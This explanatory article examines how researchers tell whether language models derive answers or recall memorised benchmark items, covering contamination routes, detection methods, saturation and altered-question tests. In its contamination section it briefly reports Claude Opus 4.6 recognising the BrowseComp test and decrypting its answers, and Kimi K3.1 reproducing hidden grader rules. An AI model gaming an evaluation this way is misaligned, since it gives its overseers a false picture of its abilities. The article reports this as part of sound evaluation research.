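# Using dialogue to test whether language models understand or repeat memorised patterns

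## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Dialogue-based testing evaluates language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by talking with them about their answers. An examiner (a person or another model) disputes an answer, asks follow-up questions, or withholds information the model needs so that it has to ask. The method responds to a weakness of ordinary tests, which give a correct answer the same mark whether the model worked it out or could give it because the question, or one much like it, was in the text it learned from. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) asked in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* whether the model was reasoning from a deep understanding of truth and logic or relying on memorised patterns. They proposed to find out through conversation, which is how people usually test one another's understanding.

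A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. After many rounds of this on text from across the internet, the network can continue almost any passage. Developers then tune it to behave like a conversation partner, in a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, calls post-training. They train the model on example responses, reward outputs that people prefer, and reward correct answers in mathematics and programming. The training text is one place where test questions can appear before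 the model is tested on them, and tuning towards what people like affects how the model responds when somebody disagrees with it.

Most measurements of language models come from static benchmarks, which are fixed, usually public sets of questions with known answers, each asked once and scored. One widely used benchmark, GSM8K, contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, reviewed 213 studies of models solving word problems and found GSM8K in 146 of them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had a baseline score of 16% on GSM8K. On a sample of 100 of the problems, GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 98% of the time. Some of that rise is surely skill, but some may come from contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training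 data, and the score alone does not show how much.

Newer models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a problem that needs an unpredictable number of steps may not fit into one pass. Writing intermediate results in the chain of thought and reading them back lets the model take as many steps as the problem needs.

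### Four routes to one answer

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical GSM8K problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars, and she has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The answer is 5 dollars, and a model can reach that answer in at least four ways.

One way is verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces a solution that appeared with the problem in its training text, as a person recites a song lyric. The model outputs the 5 because a 5 came next in that text, and it does no arithmetic. Researchers can check for this by giving a model the opening of a training passage and seeing whether it produces the rest exactly. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models memorise, uses this procedure.

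Suppose instead that the training text did not include Betty's problem but did include a web page about Omar, who is saving for a 100-dollar helmet, has half the money, and gets 15 dollars from an aunt and twice that from an uncle. If the model matches Betty's problem to Omar's and gives Omar's answer, which is also 5, it is recalling a near-duplicate. Someone who searched the training data for Betty's exact words would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the question was new to the model.

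A model can also fill in a solution template that it has stored after seeing hundreds of savings problems. The template might be "price, minus savings, minus a gift, minus a multiple of that gift", and the model puts in the numbers to get 100 − 50 − 15 − 2 × 15 = 5. It does the arithmetic without working out which quantities matter and how they depend on one another. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas a model that has seen 10,000 can solve the next one by something like muscle memory.

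A model that derives the answer works it out from the problem itself. The question is how much more money Betty needs, so the model needs the price and the total she will have. It first calculates the grandparents' gift, which is twice the parents' gift, or 2 × 15 = 30. Betty will have 50 + 15 + 30 = 95, so she still needs 100 − 95 = 5. Nwadike and colleagues call this reasoning if the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate results.

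Small changes to the problem would pull the routes apart. Let the wallet cost 110 dollars, or let Betty first repay 8 dollars from her savings to her brother. If each route ran in its pure form, the answers would be these:

| Route | Original problem | Wallet costs 110 | Betty repays 8 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| Recall of a near-duplicate | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
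| Filling in a template | 5 | 10 | 5 (wrong) |
| Derivation | 5 | 10 | 13 |

A static benchmark that contains only the original problem records the same answer, 5, four times. The table also makes changing the questions look slightly more effective than it is, because a model with a larger stock of templates might have one that includes a debt. The boundary between filling in a template and deriving an answer depends on how much the problem's structure differs from anything in the training data, and outsiders rarely know that for a commercial model.

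### Evidence for recall and for derivation

Ye and colleagues avoided this difficulty by controlling all of their model's training data. They generated artificial school maths problems from random networks of dependent quantities and trained a small model on them from scratch. They defined a template as a solution with the numbers, names and wording removed. GSM8K has at most about 8,000 templates, while their harder set has at least 90 trillion, far more than a network of roughly 100 million weights could store. No template in the test had appeared in training, yet the model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. It also solved problems that needed more steps than any it had seen (28 to 32 operations in the harder set, after training on at most 21), and it almost always left out calculations that the question did not require. The result shows that a network trained only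 to predict text can learn to derive answers, although the problems are stilted, the arithmetic is simplified, and Ye and colleagues decline to extend the result directly to large commercial models.

Some critics doubt this on principle. Strohmaier and colleagues hold that a model completing "three plus two is" does not calculate; it has learned that "five" usually comes next. That inference is too quick. The training objective fixes what a network has to achieve and leaves open how it does so, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue, and their best example happens to be a case of addition. In an experiment that they recount, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. At first the network simply memorised the sums it was shown: it got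 every training example right and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. When the researchers examined the weights, they found that the network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles by the rules of trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

The network outputs the correct answer to a training sum, such as 13 for 55 + 71 (modulo 113), whether it looks the answer up or computes it. An examiner who asked only about training sums would have seen a perfect score throughout and missed the change from lookup to computation. The change was gradual, and for a while the network contained both methods. The researchers could switch off either one to see how well the other did alone.

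Riddles provide evidence of recall in large commercial models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the reader only has to count the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Given the first 40% of each real riddle, the models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version. This is hard to explain unless many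 of the correct answers came from recall.

The models in this experiment ran without extended reasoning and were told to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had little room to work anything out. The results show what models do by default, and they may be capable of much more. The results also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to the literal reading on most of the altered riddles.

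### Why examinations work better on people

Teachers also cannot tell from a correct answer how a student reached it, but they rely on examinations, mostly with good reason. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that examinations work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, fairly orderly ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Let F be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, and f* the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that no other interpretation in F agrees with f* on all of them. A person who answers every keystone question correctly therefore understands the concept. The same conclusion holds for a language model only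 if its possible misunderstandings are the same as people's, which is not guaranteed.

The study then tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then filled in a line that did not rhyme. The reported failure rate on yes-or-no classification is 55%, but that figure is scaled so that guessing counts as 100%, and the raw error rate was a little over 25%. The percentages are dated because newer models have overtaken all seven, but the argument about keystones does not depend on them.

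A model's chain of thought is limited evidence of how it reached an answer. Nwadike and colleagues recommend grading it because a final answer does not show where a solution went right or wrong. But worked solutions are on the internet too, and Fascendini and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised what reasoning looks like. It could recite all the steps of Betty's problem from memory, just as it could recite the answer, 5. If the model is asked afterwards how it got the answer, it generates the explanation by the same process, and that explanation may not describe what happened inside the model, though it is still useful as something further to test.

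### Understanding in a working sense

Philosophers commonly contrast understanding with knowing separate facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys a family of views on which such a student fails to grasp how things depend on one another and what would be different if something else were. Several of these philosophers also distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, since a bad explanation can feel satisfying.

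For testing purposes, understanding means the ability to derive, explain, apply and defend an answer when the problem or conversation changes so that repeating a stored answer is not enough. In the wallet problem, the test is what the model can do when the price changes or when somebody insists that the answer is 20. The definition does not address whether the model is conscious or experiences understanding.

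Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and varies by topic. A model may derive the answer to Betty's problem but recall the answer to the cowboy's. It may also change method partway through a task. Beckmann and Queloz describe a network trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal record of the board for most of a game. It seems to rely on this record less in the last moves, possibly because simpler rules of thumb are enough by then. The question "does this model understand?" is therefore too coarse unless it specifies a kind of problem.

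Using memory does not rule out understanding. Anyone who solves Betty's problem remembers that half of 100 is 50, and people often take much cruder shortcuts. In a French study from 1980, cited by Strohmaier and colleagues, 78% of first- and second-graders gave a number when told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Models also combine recall with reasoning. In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages with invented people, places and dates but the same structure, then asked the same reasoning questions about both versions. All nine models did worse on the invented passages when the answer depended on the altered details, by up to 15.7 percentage points. When they failed, however, they rarely gave the real-world answer they might have stored. Familiar material seems to have made the reasoning easier rather than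 replaced it.

Because a model can both remember and think, an examiner should look for evidence that favours one account of a given answer over the other. Betty's 5 is poor evidence, because all four routes lead to it. Better evidence would be an observation that is likely if the model derives its answers and unlikely if it recalls them.

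## How test questions reach training data and what they do to scores

A model can recall an answer only if the question, or something close to it, was in its training data. Most developers try to keep test questions out, because a contaminated score misleads them too. But they train on more text than anyone could read, and questions from public benchmarks can be collected along with other text from the web.

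### How the questions get in

Test questions reach training data most directly through the benchmark's own files, which researchers often publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. A program that collects web pages for training downloads the files, and the questions enter the training data unless somebody filters them out. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023) distinguishes cases where only the questions get in from cases where the answers do too. Contamination with answers is generally worse, because the model can learn which answer goes with which question.

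Filtering a test's files out of the training data does not remove copies of its questions from other pages, because people paste them into blog posts, lecture notes and forum threads and work through the solutions there. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. They flagged a question if the top five results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the sample met both conditions. This is only indirect evidence about any particular model, which may never have trained on those pages. The figures for individual subjects are also shaky, since the 66.7% for philosophy is six questions out of nine.

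In programming, the solution can be public before the benchmark exists. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real software, and its 500 tasks come from problems that the maintainers of 12 open-source projects had already fixed in public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many model developers train on those projects, so a model can learn the answers without seeing the benchmark. A model with web access may not need to have trained on the answers, because it can come across them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

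Questions also reach training data with their wording changed, as when teachers rename the characters in a problem or websites translate it. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a translation can help by training two small models on translated benchmarks and then giving them the English originals. After training on the Spanish version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B's score on the English version rose from 63.8% to 80.6%. Training on the French version of MathQA, a set of maths problems, raised its English score from 42.0% to 95.1%. Not every translation helped, and training on a Chinese version of a science test lowered the English score. The researchers also trained the models on the test questions far more intensively than an accidental leak would.

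Test questions can also enter training data during post-training. Developers assemble large collections of questions with good answers, and some of these contain benchmark items or close imitations. Outsiders can rarely check for this, but they can with Olmo 3 because its developers publish all of its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the data for one post-training stage. The Olmo team, which was reporting ZebraLogic scores, had filtered its data, but the questions remained. It has since corrected the mistake.

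Finally, a developer can deliberately train a model on the test questions to raise its score. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from carelessness. There is also no sharp line between this and benchmaxxing, the term Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) use in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* for training on imitations of a benchmark's questions, or tuning a model to its answer format, without using the test questions themselves.

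### Searching the training text

Developers who have the training data usually look for contamination by matching n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. According to Li, OpenAI flagged a test example for GPT-3 if it shared any 13-gram with the training text, and Google flagged one for PaLM if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training text. Long sequences rarely match by chance, so a match usually means that the training data contains some of the test example's text.

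A paraphrase defeats both rules. Take the opening of the wallet problem and a reworded version:

- Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars, and she has half the money.
- Half of the 100 dollars that a wallet costs is already in Betty's purse.

The original sentence has 14 words, so it contains two 13-grams and seven 8-grams. The reworded version contains none of them. The longest sequences the two sentences share are "a wallet" and "100 dollars", and a filter that searched for matches that short would throw away most of the internet. Yet a model that learned the answer from one version could easily use it for the other.

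Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and converted each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they retrieved the closest pieces and had another language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found such a "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They then ran these duplicates through the filters that developers use. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

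The embedding method also makes errors. The researchers checked the judging model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other, and it wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. A larger obstacle is that the method needs the training data, which most companies keep secret.

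N-gram matching can also flag examples when the overlapping text reveals little about the answers. For GPT-3, it flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. Such benchmarks typically take their passages from Wikipedia, so much of the overlap was probably in the passages and not in the questions or answers. On one of the three, SQuAD, GPT-3 scored only about 6% lower on the examples that were not flagged.

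### Testing the model instead

When the training data are secret, an auditor has to look for traces in the model's behaviour. One trace is how predictable the model finds the test. Li uses this measure, a form of perplexity:

P(d) = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

Here d is a text of N tokens, and q is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprise values are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits. If the text appeared so often in training that the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the average falls to about 0.15 bits.

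A low value could also mean that the text is simple, so Li compared each benchmark with older text that the model had probably trained on and with text written after the model's release, both of the same kind and length as the benchmark. On three reading-comprehension benchmarks, the values for GPT-3 and Meta's larger LLaMA models were closer to those for the older text. This shows that the models had trained on Wikipedia text, but they may not have seen the questions, because Li measured only the Wikipedia passages. In a small sample of MMLU sources, Li found no clear sign of contamination.

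An ordinary average also gives a lot of weight to words that are easy to predict in any text. Min-K% probability, which *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists as a standard detector, uses only the tokens that were hardest to predict. With K set to 20 and a passage of 50 tokens, the auditor takes the ten tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Any model can predict the "of" in "half of the money", but an odd surname or an unusual price is hard to predict without having seen the passage. If even the hardest tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably trained on the text.

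The method fails when a question consists of stock phrases and round numbers, because few of its tokens are surprising even to a model that has never seen it. A paraphrase changes which tokens are surprising, so a model trained on the paraphrase may appear not to have seen the question. The auditor also has to decide how high a score is suspicious, which requires comparable text that the model has definitely not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined three newer statistical methods under realistic conditions, with small benchmarks and post-trained models. One could still detect exposure when given a reference set that the model had not seen and that closely resembled the benchmark. None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

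A more intuitive method is to ask the model for a missing answer option. Suppose a question about the capital of Australia offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Auckland. The auditor hides Auckland, tells the model that Canberra is correct, and asks for the fourth option. Nobody could deduce Auckland from the rest of the question, so a model that produces it has probably seen the item. Hiding Sydney instead would provide little evidence, because a model could easily guess it.

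Reddy and Karmakar tried this on their 513 MMLU questions with six models, which restored the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time on average. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes partial matches and cases in which the model filled in a word missing from the question itself, which a fluent reader can often do in an unfamiliar text. DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It never restored an option exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, and in the same study it answered only 29% of four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

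*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) added a control by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on questions newly generated from textbooks as well as on established benchmarks. The models guessed hidden answer options far more often on the established benchmarks, but they sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. A raw success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a rate for new questions to compare it with, and even then one set of options may be easier to guess than the other.

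The method can also miss contamination entirely. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B directly on the English MMLU test until it scored 98%, but its success rate at supplying a hidden option fell from 8.2% to 4.8%. They also tried a statistical test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. The test flagged two of the six models trained on English test sets. It flagged only one of the 42 trained on translations, fewer than the roughly two false positives expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

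### Contaminated benchmarks in 2026

The clearest recent evidence that test questions reach training data comes from models that recite the test. Qin and colleagues studied four base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. Some of these models continued with the benchmark's own questions, in order, including questions that were not in their input. In one case the model reproduced a typo from the original ("examble").

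The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the correct answer. These are some of the results for 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
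| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model could hardly write out hundreds of test questions verbatim without having trained on them. The researchers identify one exception, WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by a word. A model that has seen one sentence can often construct the other, and all four models "leaked" between 12% and 15% of the test. The zeros are less informative, because a model may not recite a question it trained on when prompted in this way. The experiment also does not show whether Baidu, which makes ERNIE, included the tests by accident or on purpose.

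Post-trained models show subtler signs of contamination. In Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, hidden programs check a model's work against rules that the model cannot see. Qin and colleagues cite a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor never did. When Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, they found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. A language model identified these rules, and some examples are weaker than others. In one, the model was asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody and gave the vocal ranges that the hidden test uses, but it may have known them already because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices. Schaeffer and Räuker report stronger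 evidence: Kimi K3.1 kept following an old rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

SWE-bench Verified is the most prominent benchmark that a developer has abandoned over contamination. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a checked and corrected version of an earlier test, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with 15 turns to vary its approach. Because GPT-5 could see the original fix, a model judge checked that it had not given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit shows that the leading models had seen some of the test, but not how much this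 raised their scores.

OpenAI's case also rested on faulty tasks. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. Such faults can give contaminated models an advantage. One task could be passed only by adding a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its chain of thought included the fact that the parameter was introduced around that version of the software. A better programmer who did not already know about the parameter would have failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found less contamination there, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

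### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen without any contamination. If every student in a class can do long division, a long-division test will not rank them, even if none of them saw the questions beforehand. A benchmark can also be contaminated without being saturated, since the best models may still score well below its ceiling.

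Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 95% and 94% give an S of about 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. Scores of 95% and 85% give an S below 0.01.

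By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on a debatable choice. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating, so it treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, although their ranking changes little. The index can also be high when the top models are all stuck at the same low score, which the researchers call stagnation.

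If contamination were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with secret questions should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference between public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones, too few to settle the matter. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news, since models may have mastered the task. But scores can also level off because the tests are faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, partly because the tests rejected many correct repairs.

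### An inflated score can hide real skill

A model that has seen a test might have passed without seeing it, just as a student who stole the exam paper may also have studied. Yet people often treat evidence that a model has seen a test as evidence that it could not have passed otherwise.

Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. On GSM8K, ERNIE dropped from 91.2% to 17.2%. This method counts every memorised question as a failure, so 17.2% is not a measure of ERNIE's real ability in arithmetic. About 19.9% of the GSM8K questions did not leak, and ERNIE's correct answers to them make up 17.2% of the whole test, so it solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, compared with about 92%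 of the leaked ones. Some of the unrecited questions may also have been in its training data, so 86% is not a reliable measure either. But these numbers are compatible with ERNIE having memorised most of the test and being able to solve most of it anyway.

Training on near-copies of test questions can also raise scores on questions the model has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Plain recall cannot explain the gain on the unseen half. When they mixed in near-copies at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the rate in real data, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy on a different set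 of detective puzzles did not improve. However, Olmo was already close to guessing on those puzzles, so they were poorly suited to detecting a modest gain in skill.

Contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning here. One of the MBPP exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data contain a different function that does the same job. Many programming textbooks contain one too. Most people would say that a student who learned the technique from such a book and could use it in a new program had learned to program.

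To separate memorisation from skill, researchers would ideally compare a contaminated model with a clean one that had the same training except for the test questions. Hou and colleagues do this for each question, using the share of sampled answers that are correct. Suppose the clean model answers one question correctly in seven attempts out of ten and another in none, while the contaminated model always answers both correctly. Memorisation has added three successes in ten on the first question and all ten on the second, but with only one attempt per question, a benchmark would simply show two correct answers. Researchers can build such pairs from small open models. Commercial models normally have no clean version to test, so outside examiners need another way to find out what the model can do without the memorised answer.

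## What new, altered and unsolved questions show without a conversation

An examiner without access to a version of a commercial model that never trained on a public test can still change the questions. If the model did train on the test, it should lose its advantage on a new test of the same difficulty, and the gap between the two scores is a rough estimate of that advantage. The examiner still asks each question once and marks the answer.

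GSM1k, from 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. Researchers at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new word problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, then gave models both sets. Some families of smaller models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The comparison depends on how closely the two sets match, because slightly harder new problems would lower every model's score, and the drop would look like contamination.

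A new question may also be a near-duplicate of an old one, which is hard to rule out. For *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) regularly collect newly published news, fiction, code and scientific papers and measure how well base models predict the text, but they note that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test set. Their benchmark also measures text prediction rather than reasoning, and a model could predict the wording of a new maths problem very well without being able to solve it.

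### Changing the numbers

Varying old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, had a language model turn each GSM8K test problem into a template with blanks for the numbers, together with a short program that computes the answer. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, for a total of 3. With 10 bolts of blue fibre, the program returns 15. The model first proposed filling the blank with any whole number from 1 to 100, but 7 bolts of blue would require 3.5 bolts of white, so human checkers restricted it to even numbers. The checkers changed about 60% of the proposed ranges and 15% of the programs.

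The checkers also found seven GSM8K problems whose official answers were wrong. An examiner can use such mistakes, because a model that gives the official wrong answer has quite possibly seen it.

Every model did worse with new numbers. GPT-4o fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, and Microsoft's small Phi 3 Mini fell from 78.0% to 42.0%. Qian and colleagues took the drops as a sign that many models had trained on GSM8K, but one of their own examples suggests another explanation. In the original problem, Marisa gets 5 dollars a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the rest for 5 days, which comes to 20 dollars. In the new version she gets 68 dollars, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each and saves for 76 days:

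(68 − 5 × 0.52) × 76 = 4,970.40

The model answered 197.60, which is what Marisa spends on lollipops in 76 days, rather than repeating the old answer, 20. It attempted the new problem, which had much more awkward arithmetic, but ended up calculating the wrong quantity, a mistake that a model that had never seen GSM8K might also have made. Qian and colleagues replaced the answer options on a multiple-choice science test, which made the arithmetic no harder. Accuracy on that test fell by only 4% to 11% of its original value, compared with 24% to 59% on GSM8K.

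Like VarBench, GSM-Symbolic generates new versions of school maths problems, using 100 templates. Both tests keep the structure of each problem fixed, so a model can pass by filling in a memorised template.

### Pairing a paraphrase with an edit

An examiner can learn more by changing each question in two ways. A paraphrase changes the wording but should leave the answer alone, while an edit changes one number and should change the answer. Betty's problem could have these versions:

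- **Original:** Betty has half the price of a 100-dollar wallet. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. She needs 5 dollars more.
- **Paraphrase:** Betty's grandparents give her double what her parents give, which is 15 dollars. She already had half of the 100 dollars that her new wallet costs. She still needs 5 dollars.
- **Edit:** The wording is the same as in the original, but her parents give 12 dollars. Her grandparents therefore give 24, she has 50 + 12 + 24 = 86, and she needs 14 dollars more.

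The edit needs some care. If her parents gave 20 dollars, Betty would have 110 dollars, and the question of how much more she needs would make no sense. With a sensible edit, the model's two new answers suggest different things about the original one:

| Answer to paraphrase | Answer to edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | The model derives the answer or fills in a template |
| 5 | 5 | It recognises the problem in either wording and recalls the answer |
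| Wrong | 5 | It recalls the answer only from the original wording |
| 5 | 38 | It tries to calculate but forgets the grandparents |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* to explain a puzzling result. They tested three open models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. When they prevented the largest model from writing any chain of thought, it still got about 20% of the problems right at the first attempt in languages such as English and Chinese. It might have calculated the answers silently or remembered them.

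The researchers took the problems that each model had solved without a chain of thought at least once in ten attempts, then paraphrased and edited them. The models again had ten attempts at each version. These are the results in English:

| Model size (weights) | Old answer to edit, no chain of thought | Old answer to edit, with chain of thought | Correct on paraphrase, no chain of thought | Correct on paraphrase, with chain of thought |
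|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them. In Swahili, the smallest model repeated the old answer to 52% of the edited problems without a chain of thought and to 19% with one. This fits the idea that models use memorised answers when they cannot calculate new ones.

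The figures for recall are probably too high, because about 10% of the edits accidentally left the answer unchanged, so the "old" answer was still correct. The evidence for recomputing is also weaker than it looks. The study does not report how often the models gave the new correct answer, and a model that did not repeat the old answer may have made a mistake. The researchers also did not run the original problems again for comparison. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem at each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Such a problem could easily get into the study by luck, and the model could then fail it on a second round with exactly the same wording, so some of the failures on paraphrases may be due to chance rather than the paraphrasing.

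### Invented facts in familiar passages

Much of what a model could recall concerns real people and events, which school arithmetic barely covers. Tighidet and colleagues built MemoReason, a September 2026 benchmark of rewritten Wikipedia passages, from the introductions of 100 articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. They prepared 12 questions and ten invented versions for each introduction. The invented details had to keep each passage coherent. Events stayed in order, for example, and if a passage gave a total number of casualties, the dead and injured had to add up to it. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking it, intervening in almost half the questions and answers.

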